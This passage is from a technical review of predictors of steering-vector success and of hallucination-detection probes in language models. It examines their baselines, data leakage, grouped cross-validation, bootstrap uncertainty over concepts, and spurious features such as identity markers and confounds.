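Directions that strongly affect the prediction get more weight in the next round. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that affect the prediction most, and they can also serve as steering vectors. Beaglehole and colleagues train one such predictor per layer, project each layer's activations onto its leading directions, and train a final predictor on the combined projections.

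The table gives F1 scores from tests on several hallucination benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B. HaluEval-general tests whether directions learned from question answering work for hallucinations in general, and HaluEval-Wild involves sorting queries into six categories.

| Predictor | HaluEval | HaluEval-general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature machine, best layer | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.674 |
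| Linear regression, best layer | 0.922 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.927 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.658 |
| Feature machine, all layers | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 0.931 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 0.619 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.934 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 0.650 |

The feature machine beats logistic regression by a wide margin on HaluEval-general and FAVA, but most of that margin cannot come from nonlinearity, because linear regression also does far better than logistic regression on both. On FAVA, logistic regression had an accuracy of 57.8% but an F1 of only 0.235, which suggests that it rarely predicted a hallucination. A different threshold might have closed much of the gap.

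Linear regression is therefore the more informative baseline. The feature machine beats it in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 0.01 to 0.03, which is well within the variation between random splits on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild. The largest gain is 0.052, on HaluEval-general with a single layer. On that task, at least, combining layers helped more than using a nonlinear predictor. It raised linear regression's score by 0.094 and reduced the feature machine's advantage to 0.009.

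The feature machine's success does not carry over to trees either. It computes similarity from distances, and its matrix M can emphasise a direction at any angle to the axes, so, unlike with trees, rotating the activations does not change its predictions.

### Predicting steering from a few numbers

In steering, some researchers use an even simpler approach than a linear classifier: they calculate one or two statistics and check whether these rise and fall with steering success. A common choice is the discriminability index d′, which Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, use to choose a steering layer. For projections of the examples with (+) and without (−) the behaviour onto the steering vector, its formula is

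d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the two groups' projections average 5 and 1, with variances of 3 and 5, then d′ = 4/√4 = 2. For two bell-shaped groups with equal spread, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 and a d′ of 1 to 0.76. The length of the steering vector doesn't affect d′ because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested d′ on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice data sets about a model's behaviour and personality. In data sets with a higher d′, steering had a larger average effect and pushed fewer examples the wrong way. The same was true in data sets with higher directional agreement, which is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

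Braun also calculated d′ along directions from two trained classifiers, and the two groups were fully separated along them even in data sets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a behaviour can be easy to detect but hard to steer, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions and then measured separation on the same activations. A linear boundary can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever the labels.

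*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a similar statistic that is available before the model generates anything. It is the average cosine between pairs of individual differences, measured at the last token of the prompt. Steering tended to work well at layers where this average was high, so the statistic can narrow the search for a layer.

The highest correlations appear in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which uses a score called linear accessibility. The score is high when the model's representation of a concept lines up with its output. Across 24 families of two-way concepts, the rank correlation between the peak score and the largest change in probability from steering ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On two larger models, the correlation was still about 0.85 among only the 13 or 14 families with scores above 0.1, which suggests that it doesn't come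 only from separating families that can be steered from those that can't.

Khan and colleagues define a sparse-autoencoder feature's neighbour density as its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. This measure is better at ranking features by the strength they need than at predicting that strength. In one condition, its rank correlation with the required strength was −0.44, stronger than the −0.34 for a simple behavioural test, the change in refusals at a strength of 1.

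Khan and colleagues then combined density with two other measurements. Across six conditions, the combination separated features that needed a strength of 3 or less from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. For five of the conditions, they also used ridge regression to predict the logarithm of the required strength. Its cross-validated R², the share of variance explained on held-out features, ranged from −0.70 to 0.07. A negative value means the regression did worse than always predicting the average.

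They attribute the gap to their coarse grid of strengths, since most features in one condition needed a strength of exactly 2, 3 or 5. A curved relationship could also contribute, because rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, while ridge regression fits a straight line. Trees could fit a curve, but most of these conditions had fewer than 90 features, which is very little data for boosting.

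Jafari and colleagues use more detailed signals in their random forest, and one pair of them is a good example of an interaction. The branching factor measures how many next tokens the model is effectively choosing between:

B = exp(−Σ p log p)

It is 8 if eight tokens are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The other signal is a change in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

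change = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

Here p and p̂ are the token distributions implied by the unsteered and steered states, and q is the distribution implied by the steering vector. A positive change means steering moved the model towards the vector's vocabulary.

A higher branching factor may mean that the model has gained relevant options or that its output is turning into noise, and the KL change helps distinguish the two. Jafari and colleagues illustrate this with two runs that steer Gemma 2 9B towards Christianity. Their branching factors are almost identical, but only the run with the higher score (0.22 against 0.11) shows a clear KL change. The examples are hand-picked, but they show a pattern that a tree can represent and a plain weighted sum cannot.

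The forest predicts the two judges' scores with an R² of 0.47 and 0.54. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error is about 0.07 for one judge and 0.12 for the other, compared with about 0.10 and 0.17 from always predicting the average score. No run appears in both the training and test data, but a test run can share its concept with training runs at other strengths, so these results don't measure how well the forest predicts scores for unseen concepts.

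It is tempting to rank these predictors against SteerBoost, but their scores answer different questions:

| Predictor | Cases | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accessibility | 24 concept families | Largest effect of steering | Rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 |
| d′ and directional agreement | 36 data sets | Average effect and reliability | Significant rank correlations |
| Neighbour density and two other measurements | 54 to 300 sparse features per condition | Strength needed | AUROC 0.61 to 0.82 |
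| Branching factor, KL and attention | 2,304 runs | Score for concept and coherence | R² 0.47 and 0.54 |
| SteerBoost, difference-of-means vectors | Up to 337,500 attempts per model | Too weak, successful or too strong | Macro-F1 0.69 to 0.72 on unseen concepts |

A rank correlation of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a macro-F1 of 0.7, because the two have different scales and chance levels. They also measure different tasks, since d′ ranks concepts and SteerBoost predicts the outcomes of individual attempts. Even if d′ ranked all 150 concepts in the steering study perfectly by how easy they are to steer, for one model and layer it would give the same value to all 2,250 attempts at a concept, whether the strength was far too low or far too high. It could help someone choose a concept or a layer, but not a strength for a particular prompt. SteerBoost might predict individual attempts well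 mainly by detecting extreme strengths, and still rank concepts poorly. A fair comparison would average SteerBoost's predicted probability of success for each unseen concept and check whether the averages rank the concepts better than d′ does.

### Inputs that favour trees

Trees are most likely to help when a table has many rows, a moderate number of columns that are each informative alone, and effects that reverse or begin at a threshold. SteerBoost's table and the graph statistics for arithmetic fit this description fairly well. Trees also need enough examples of the rare class to find reliable interactions. The Boolean and word-problem data contain far fewer errors than the arithmetic data, which may be why trees clearly beat logistic regression only on arithmetic.

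Logistic regression is the better first choice for raw activations, but researchers could also combine it with trees by training a linear probe on the activations and giving the trees its score as an extra column. The probe would find a direction that isn't aligned with any single coordinate, and the trees could combine the score with strength, norms and other quantities. The scores for the training rows would have to come from probes trained without those rows, because otherwise the trees would rely too heavily on that column.

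Adding d′ to SteerBoost's table would be riskier. The training data contain only 120 concepts, so the d′ column would have at most 120 different values for a given model and layer, and the trees could use it to identify individual concepts. They probably already do this with vector length.

The most useful missing experiment is a multiclass logistic regression on SteerBoost's own features, with logarithms for the norms and perhaps a few products of features. This would separate the contribution of the trees from that of the features. If the regression scored about as well as SteerBoost on unseen concepts, the features would explain most of SteerBoost's performance.

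## What counts as generalising to an unseen concept

A test on unseen concepts can be easy or hard, depending on what else the training and test data share. Fan and colleagues withheld 30 concepts from SteerBoost's training data but tested it with the same language model, prompts and steering strengths. Researchers can withhold more or less, and the results support different claims depending on what they withhold.

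### A ladder of tests

The table orders the possible tests roughly by difficulty. Each row gives a hypothetical predictor that would score well on that row's test but fail the one below.

| Withheld from training | Claim that a good score supports | Predictor that passes here and fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | The predictor can fill gaps in a sweep of strengths that someone has already run | Copies the label of the nearest strength with the same prompt and concept |
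| Prompts | It works on new prompts for the concepts it was trained on | Remembers which strengths work for each concept, such as 2 to 4 for emojis |
| Concepts | It works on new concepts from the same source | Finds the most similar training concept and copies its range of strengths |
| Families of related concepts | It works on new kinds of concept | Predicts success at strengths from 1 to 3, which happens to suit every difference-of-means vector |
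| Steering methods or tasks | It does not depend on one way of making the vector, or on one task | Predicts success when steering moves the state by 20 to 40 units, whatever the method |
| Whole models | It works on models that supplied no training data | Divides that movement by the usual length of the model's states |

The whole-model test is in the last row, but its predictor could still fail in a new setting, such as an agent task with many turns.

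The steering study includes a prompt test, a concept test, and a partial test across steering methods on one model. Its data would also allow a whole-model test, in which researchers train on two of the three language models and test on the third. The feature columns would match across the models because SteerBoost numbers layers relative to the steered layer. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report transfer from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one, but they used the small model's features to predict whether the larger model would answer correctly. That is a different test, because the classifier never uses the larger model's activations.

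Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, ran a similar series of tests on probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They made the training data less and less like the test data while keeping the amount constant. The table gives results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. The last column gives results for using the probability the model gave its own answer as the predictor, which needs no training.

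| Training data | Small network on hidden states | Two-layer transformer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

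The two probes tie on familiar data, but on the most distant data one still beats chance while the other falls far below it. Scores don't always fall as the data gets more distant. The hidden-state probe did better when trained on several datasets from the wrong task than when trained on one from the right task, which suggests that variety in the training data can matter as much as similarity. Neither probe beat the untrained baseline on unfamiliar data.

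In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe to detect unsupported claims in responses from six language models, then removed one of the six from training. The test prompts were still in the training data because the other five models had answered them too. When the researchers removed those prompts as well, the AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average, and they estimated that testing on an unseen model lowers it by at most about 0.02. This is still not a whole-model test in the sense of the ladder, since one fixed model processes all the responses and produces all the activations.

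### Why random rows leak

Suppose researchers split the steering data by random rows. With difference-of-means vectors, each prompt-concept pair has 45 rows that differ only in steering strength, and neighbouring strengths usually have the same label. If the outcome goes from too weak to successful to too strong, the label changes only twice across the 45 strengths. A predictor that copies the label of the next lower strength would be wrong on two of the 45 rows, making it about 96% accurate without any information about the model's activations.

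Leakage means that training or evaluation uses information that would be unavailable in real use, so whether a shared concept counts as leakage depends on that use. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point that random splits of flight recordings can be valid, but may not test what researchers care about. A random split of the steering data would be fine for someone who wants to fill in missing strengths, but useless for predicting how a new concept behaves.

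Grouped cross-validation prevents this kind of leakage by keeping all rows of a concept in the same fold. With 150 concepts and five folds, each fold contains 30 concepts. Researchers train on four folds, test on the fifth and repeat until every concept has been in the test set once. To withhold prompts as well, they must drop every training row that uses a test prompt. If the test set takes a fifth of the concepts and a fifth of the prompts, 64% of the rows can be used for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% go unused because they pair a training concept with a test prompt or the reverse.

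The difference can be large. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs an example with 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. A classifier scored 97.0% when segments were split at random and 71.0% when it was tested on a person absent from its training data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, a small neural network that detects hallucinations from hidden states. On a Llama model, its AUROC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about the same person were kept on one side of the split. It dropped from 0.867 to 0.681 on a Mistral model and from 0.863 to 0.713 on a Qwen model. The two protocols differed in another respect too, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

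Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset with two versions of each example, which have opposite labels. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then gives the test version the wrong label because its near-copy in the training set has the opposite one. At one layer, accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when both versions were kept in the same set.

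Flexible classifiers gain more from leaked rows than simple ones do, which matters for any comparison between trees and linear models. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports leakage experiments on 2,047 ordinary tables. One experiment copied test rows into the training data. At a 10% copying rate, the average gain in AUROC, divided by its standard deviation across tables, was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost and 0.90 for random forests.

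Those three methods rank in the same order by AUPR in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic results, but the random split used there could put steps from one expression in both training and test data. Small calculations such as 5 + 9 must also recur often across expressions with single-digit numbers. The order may still reflect real interactions between features, and leakage could even have hurt the trees, because the other steps kept from a faulty solution are all correct. Splitting by expression would help to show whether leakage explains the order.

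### Near-twins in the concept list

Grouping rows by concept helps less if two concepts are nearly the same. The list of 150 concepts in the steering study contains at least twelve such pairs within a level of abstraction:

| Level | Near-twins |
|---|---|
| Low | Emojis / at least one emoji per sentence; exactly 3 / exactly 5 bullet points; exactly 2 / exactly 4 sentences; a date / a time expression; a closing sentence with "In conclusion" / "In short"; bold / italic emphasis; a JSON object / a YAML block |
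| Mid | Assertive, confident phrasing / a consistently decisive tone; acknowledging / repeatedly mentioning the user's goal |
| High | Persona of a teacher / a tutor; weighing pros and cons / a risk-benefit analysis; mentioning mathematics / mathematical reasoning |

Fan and colleagues randomly withheld 10 of the 50 concepts at each level. If one member of a pair is withheld, its twin has a 40/49 chance (about 82%) of being in training, because 40 of the other 49 concepts at that level are. The twelve pairs contain 24 concepts, so on average about four of the 30 unseen concepts (24 × 1/5 × 40/49) would have a twin in training.

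A looser definition of similarity would give a much higher number. Responses in Chinese, Japanese and Korean are three separate concepts, so if one of them is in the test set, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the others is in training. Some concepts are opposites, such as uppercase and lowercase or formal and informal tone, and their steering vectors may point in roughly opposite directions. Some closely related concepts are at different levels, such as a question-and-answer dialogue (mid) and a FAQ-style answer (high).

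SteerBoost never receives a concept's name, so a twin can only help if its measurements are similar too. This is plausible for the bullet points. If steering towards exactly three bullets nearly always fails, the trees can learn to predict failure for vectors of that length and geometry, and they will probably be right about five bullets. Twins can also cause wrong predictions, because similar activations can have different labels. For example, one emoji in a long answer satisfies "response with emojis" but not "at least one emoji per sentence". Nobody has measured how much the twins change SteerBoost's score.

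Some of the prompts are also near-duplicates, since two of the 50 ask how to make chocolate chip cookies. Fan and colleagues say the test on seen concepts uses "unseen prompt-concept combinations", but it is unclear whether every concept has the same five test prompts. If not, a test prompt may appear in the training data with other concepts, which would make this test easier than the prompt test in the ladder.

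A family test would keep all related concepts on the same side of the split. For example, researchers could remove all 19 personas from training and test only on those, then do the same for topics, languages and formatting. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with eight types of scenario, removing one type at a time. It also keeps the Chinese and English versions in separate runs, so a probe never trains on a translation of a test scenario.

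Family tests need to report results for each family separately. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several probe designs on each of 29 datasets after training them on the other 28. More complex designs did better overall, but on one dataset a plain linear probe had the highest recall and a more complex design had the lowest.

### Counting concepts instead of rows

With difference-of-means vectors, the 30 unseen concepts supply up to 67,500 rows per language model (30 × 50 × 45). If those rows were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 67,500), or about 0.002. But a predictor that misjudges a concept may get hundreds of its rows wrong together, so the number of independent test units is closer to 30. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for radio recordings cut into segments, where the estimate's precision depends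 on the number of recordings.

Assume that scores vary between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error of their average is then

0.12 / √30 = 0.022,

which is about twelve times the figure for independent rows. An average of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.74. Generating more responses for the same concepts would hardly narrow it, because the differences between concepts would remain.

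Testing all 150 concepts with grouped cross-validation would reduce the standard error to about 0.12/√150 = 0.010. It would require no new responses and only five rounds of training, which take little compute with boosted trees. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because the folds share most of their training data. Roth found that the usual 95% interval from five-fold cross-validation contained the score on a large separate sample only 55% of the time.

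Macro-F1 is not an average over concepts, so the simple formula does not apply to it directly. A bootstrap over concepts gives an interval instead:

1. Keep the trained predictor and its predictions for the 30 unseen concepts.
2. Draw 30 concepts from these at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Pool all the rows of the drawn concepts, counting a concept's rows twice if it was drawn twice, and compute macro-F1.
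4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Resampling should draw near-twin concepts together as one unit. Drawing ten concepts from each level would keep the original mix of levels. All the concepts share the same 50 prompts, so a claim about new prompts would require resampling the prompts too.

To compare two predictors, researchers should use the same draws for both and look at the difference in score. A hard concept lowers both scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across concepts, its standard error with 30 concepts is 0.009. On this assumption, the smallest lead of geometry features over SteerBoost's full set on unseen concepts (0.005) is well within the noise, and the largest (0.027) is about three standard errors.

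The bootstrap measures uncertainty about the test concepts, but the choice of training concepts matters too. Measuring its effect requires drawing new splits and retraining. Fan and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five random seeds, but they describe only one random split of the concepts and do not say whether each seed redraws it. If the split stayed the same, the standard deviations do not include the effect of choosing different concepts.

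Researchers also have to decide how much to weight each concept. Fan and colleagues exclude prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered response already counts as a success, so some concepts have fewer rows and less influence on a pooled score. A predictor can also raise its pooled score by separating easy concepts from hard ones, even if it can't separate good steering strengths from bad ones within a concept. Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar effect for their best detector, which combines the probe with another method. Its AUROC was 0.924 on pooled responses but 0.896 when averaged over the six language models, whose rates of unsupported claims ranged from 9% to 56%.

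A concept that never succeeds has no meaningful F1 score for success, which makes it hard to average F1 over concepts. *Latent Undertow* has the same problem with AUROC, which it averages over only seven of its 29 datasets. Accuracy can be computed for every concept, so it would be useful to report alongside macro-F1.

### Tuning on seen concepts

Fan and colleagues tuned on validation prompts that cover the same 120 concepts as the training data. Tuning on these prompts favours features and settings that help the trees recognise a familiar concept. Suppose shallow trees score 0.76 on the validation prompts and 0.72 on unseen concepts, while deeper trees, which use vector length to identify concepts, score 0.80 and 0.69. Tuning would select the deeper trees, although they are worse on unseen concepts.

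The feature groups show the same conflict. Adding dynamics and conditions to geometry always helped on seen concepts but usually hurt on unseen ones. Researchers could avoid this by setting aside 24 of the 120 seen concepts for tuning, then retraining on all 120 with the chosen settings and testing once on the 30 unseen concepts.

Choosing settings by their score on the 30 unseen concepts would create a different bias, because the top score may be partly due to chance. Roth found that picking the best of ten models by test score raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Some of that gain reflects real differences in quality between the models.

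The bias can also be very small. Rathmayr and colleagues picked the best of 84 versions of their detector on one half of the test data, then scored it on the other half. Its AUROC was only 0.002 higher on the first half.

This bias affects the advice to use geometry features alone for new concepts, because that advice is based on the same 30 concepts that supply the scores. If the two feature sets were equally good and the difference between their scores had a standard error of 0.009, picking the higher-scoring one would overstate its score by about 0.004 on average. That is nearly as large as geometry's smallest advantage but much smaller than its largest. Comparing the two feature sets on a fresh set of concepts would avoid this bias.

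### Distance from training

"Unseen" is a matter of degree, because no test set is completely new. All 150 steering concepts come from one research team's list, and every test concept is more similar to some training concepts than to others. Removing whole families from the training data makes the nearest training concept more distant, but there will still be a nearest one. Researchers can report how the score changes with distance from the training data.

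One possible measure of an unseen concept's distance from the training concepts is 1 minus the largest absolute cosine between its steering vector and any training concept's vector. Using the absolute value means that opposites such as uppercase and lowercase count as close. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the most favourable curve.

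*Refnd* (2026) examines models that predict how well short proteins kill microbes. In a random split, 1,494 of the test proteins had close relatives in the training set and only 231 did not. The models predicted much better for proteins with close relatives, so the overall score gave little indication of how well they would do on new protein families.

Suppose the 15 unseen steering concepts nearest to the training concepts score 0.76 on average and the 15 farthest score 0.66. The overall average of 0.71 would then overestimate the score for an unusual concept. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.12 × √(2/15) = 0.044, so 30 concepts are barely enough to detect it. Using all 150 concepts from grouped cross-validation would reduce the standard error to about 0.020.

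Distant concepts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to distance. To check this, researchers could remove each test concept's closest relatives from the training set, retrain the probe, and compare its scores on that concept before and after. The test concept stays the same, so its own difficulty cannot explain a drop. Removing the same number of random concepts instead would control for the smaller training set.

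When a probe does worse on an unseen concept, badly placed thresholds may explain part of the drop. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests probes on a dataset absent from training and adjusts their thresholds so that the share of positive predictions matches the training data. This needs no test labels, but it assumes that the new data have a similar share of positives. That assumption is doubtful for steering, because success rates differ between concepts. On Qwen3-1.7B with difference-of-means vectors, 10% of steering attempts succeed for low-level concepts and 24% for mid-level ones.

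Activations may contain information about the outcome even when a predictor scores poorly on concepts far from its training data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could do well when trained and tested on the same dataset, even where probes trained on other datasets failed. The relationship between activations and correct answers seemed to change from one dataset to the next. If steering is similar, a predictor might need some labelled steering attempts on a distant concept before it works for that concept.

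## How a predictor can be accurate without tracking the mechanism

A test on unseen concepts measures how well a predictor works, but not why. SteerBoost's features may measure the computation that determines whether steering succeeds, or only something correlated with that computation in the data.

### Spurious structure and overfitting

A feature is spurious if it predicts the outcome in the available data but has no stable link to what produces the outcome. Suppose the training and test rows both come from a distribution P, and let Q be a distribution in which the model computes the same way but the cases differ, such as new concepts or a different selection of reasoning steps. A spurious feature predicts the outcome under P, but less well or not at all under Q.

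Unlike overfitting, relying on a spurious feature does not lower a predictor's score on held-out rows, because whatever links the feature to the outcome in the training rows also links them in the held-out rows. An overfitted predictor scores lower on held-out rows because it relies on chance patterns in its training rows that are not true of P as a whole.

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) simulates a simple case in which a binary variable, called a confound, raises both a feature and the outcome, and nothing else connects the two. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the confound, so their correlation with each other is about 0.71², or 0.5. A small decision tree trained on 70% of the rows explained 29% of the variance in the outcome on the other 30%. The feature would be useless for predicting the outcome in new data where the confound never changed.

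Experiments on other data show several ways a predictor can be accurate without tracking the mechanism. The possibility that the same is true of SteerBoost and CRV is mostly inferred from the design of the studies, because nobody has published the controls that would settle it.

### Markers of identity

A steering vector's length is almost unique to its concept, so gradient-boosted trees can use it to identify the concept. Suppose the emoji vector has a length of 3.12 and works at strengths from 2 to 4, while the sarcasm vector has a length of 3.27 and works from 5 to 8. Two thresholds on length isolate the emoji rows, and two on strength isolate the successful ones among them. With enough splits, the trees become a lookup table of each concept's working strengths.

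A lookup table with an entry for each seen concept would do well on new prompts for those concepts. Fan and colleagues found that the range of working strengths differs greatly between concepts and less between prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B with difference-of-means vectors, a predictor using only strength and vector length scores 78.1 on seen concepts, close to the 79.6 for the full feature set. Its score falls to 64.1 on unseen concepts, for which a lookup table has no entry.

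Memorising concepts would produce this drop, but the drop does not prove that the trees use length only to identify the concept. Strength times length gives the size of the push, which affects the outcome. This is probably partly why the two numbers still score well above 33 on unseen concepts. A tree can therefore use length as a spurious marker of the concept in one split and as a relevant physical quantity in another.

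Researchers could separate the two uses by replacing each concept's vector length with a random number unique to that concept and retraining the trees on the conditions alone. If the score on seen concepts stayed near 78, the trees would need the length only to identify the concept. A lower score would mean that the size of the vector matters too. Deleting the length column from the full table would not remove this identifier, because dividing the movement at the steered layer by the strength recovers the length.

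Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, demonstrate an identity marker in a different task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the names and descriptions of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses and asked for their catalogue identifiers. They counted a response as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. A classifier given only the identifiers in the response predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.983.

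The classifier could do this because whether an identifier exists never changes, and the same identifiers appeared in both the training and test rows. A probe on the hidden states at the identifier tokens reached 0.944. Those states almost certainly encode which identifier the model wrote, so the probe could score well by recognising familiar strings, even if nothing in the states distinguished inventing an identifier from recalling one. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how well the probe would work on unseen identifiers.

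### Clues in the text

A steering attempt may have visibly succeeded or failed by the time SteerBoost makes its prediction. Six tokens can often show whether steering worked for ten of the 50 low-level concepts. These are responding in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, writing in upper or lower case, and opening with "Let me", "Of course", a greeting, a question or praise for the user's question. Very strong steering can also ruin the opening, as in Fan and colleagues' example of over-steering towards emojis, where the response is just a string of emojis.

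SteerBoost's features depend on the tokens, even though it does not receive them directly. The steering vector comes from texts that show the concept, so an opening full of emojis should raise SteeringAffinity even if the steering is weak. The features that subtract the unsteered state depend less on the text because both runs process the same tokens, but the text can still affect how later layers respond to the steering.

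A visible symptom may be a legitimate predictor, because steering causes the text and the link may hold for new concepts. But a good score may then reflect the text rather than the mechanism. If a classifier given the concept's name and the first six tokens matched SteerBoost, researchers could predict the outcome without looking inside the model. Fan and colleagues compare SteerBoost only with a linear probe on a hidden state, which depends on the same tokens, so the role of visible symptoms remains an inference.

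The reasoning study provides a partial check. When Zhao and colleagues built the arithmetic graphs before the model wrote the step, the AUROC kept about 85% of its margin over chance, while the AUPR fell from 28.9 to 12.1. Symptoms in the finished step therefore cannot explain most of the AUROC's margin, though they may help identify the most obvious errors.

An outcome can also be predictable from the prompt, before the model writes anything. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 with clarifying questions instead of an answer. A linear probe on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted which requests would get clarifying questions with a balanced accuracy of 0.866, where 0.5 is chance.

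Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, or about 60% of the larger model's margin over chance, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents that. The remaining margin is better evidence of something specific to the 70B model, although Jalal-Kamali notes that the larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail.

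### Artefacts of the data set

How researchers select and label cases can make an easy distinction look like a hard one. On word problems, Zhao and colleagues told the judge to mark every introductory phrase ("Let's solve this step by step") and every accurate restatement of the problem as correct. These steps involve little or no calculation, and their attribution graphs may look quite different from those of calculation steps.

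Suppose 30% of the correct steps are of this kind. A classifier that recognised them perfectly, but ranked all other steps at random, would have an AUROC of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

CRV's AUROC on word problems is 0.70. The 30% is hypothetical, and Zhao and colleagues do not report the true share, but the example shows that this score could come largely from separating calculations from filler. Scoring CRV only on steps that contain a calculation would test this.

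Trivial steps may also explain a pattern in one of the study's plots. Zhao and colleagues projected the graph statistics into two dimensions and found that the wrong steps formed a dense cluster within the correct ones, while some correct steps occupied a region with no wrong steps. They call this region a "zone of computational integrity", but it might just contain introductions and restatements.

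Dropping every step after the first error can have a similar effect. A closing line such as "The final answer is −490" stays in the data only if every earlier step was correct, so nearly all closing lines are correct too. The rule alone does not make late steps more or less likely to be wrong, because it keeps every step whose earlier steps were all correct. Step number can still predict errors if hard calculations tend to come at certain points in a solution.

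Graph size could give the trees a rough measure of where a step occurs. The transcoders cap the number of active features per token, so the total for a text should be roughly proportional to its length. Zhao and colleagues list this total among five statistics that are highly predictive on word problems. If they count the features before pruning the graph, as their description suggests, the total may mostly measure how much text comes before the end of the step.

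Zhao and colleagues report no baseline that uses only step number, text length or graph size. Their separate scores for 5, 7 and 10 operators control for the length of the expression, but not for the position of a step within the solution, so it is unclear whether CRV relies on position. Training the same trees on only those three features would largely answer this.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found an artefact of this kind in hallucination-detection corpora where the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own, a procedure called teacher forcing. The artefact raised AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used corpora, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for it. Two supervised probes on hidden states still reached 0.91 on one corpus, so the artefact did not account for every good result. The data of Fan and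 colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues avoid this particular problem because the studied models wrote the text themselves.

### Removing a variable and finding it again

Researchers who suspect a confound often try to subtract its influence from the features. This can fail with trees, as Steier (2026) found in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*. Steier studied models that predict the properties of molecules, and wanted to know how much their activations encode about geometry (how the atoms are arranged) beyond composition (which elements are present and in what proportions).

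Composition consisted of six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and a standardised atom count. For 2,000 molecules, Steier used linear regression to predict every activation coordinate from these numbers and kept what was left:

residual = X − Zβ

Here X contains the activations, Z the six composition numbers and β the regression coefficients. Steier estimated β on the training molecules only.

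To check the method, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from the residual. This target depends on composition alone, so a purely geometric residual should contain no information about it. Ridge regression, a linear method, had an R² of about −0.003 on all six models, while gradient-boosted trees had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Let z take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let an activation equal z³. The best straight line through these points has the slope

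β = Σz⁴ / Σz² = 34/10 = 3.4,

and subtracting 3.4z leaves the residual in the last column:

| z | Activation z³ | Linear part 3.4z | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −6.8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The products of z and the residual add up to zero (2.4 − 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 + 2.4), so the two are uncorrelated and a linear probe detects no relationship between them. But each value of z has a different residual, so a tree that splits the residual at −1.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8 recovers z exactly.

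The tree in this example finds a real signal that linear removal left behind. Steier calls the trees' scores inflated, which is fair if they are meant to measure geometry. They may still be accurate measures of what the residual contains, and Steier acknowledges that nonlinear functions of composition remain in it. The scores also come from cross-validation, so overfitting cannot explain them. A better linear eraser would not solve the problem, because it would still remove only the linear part.

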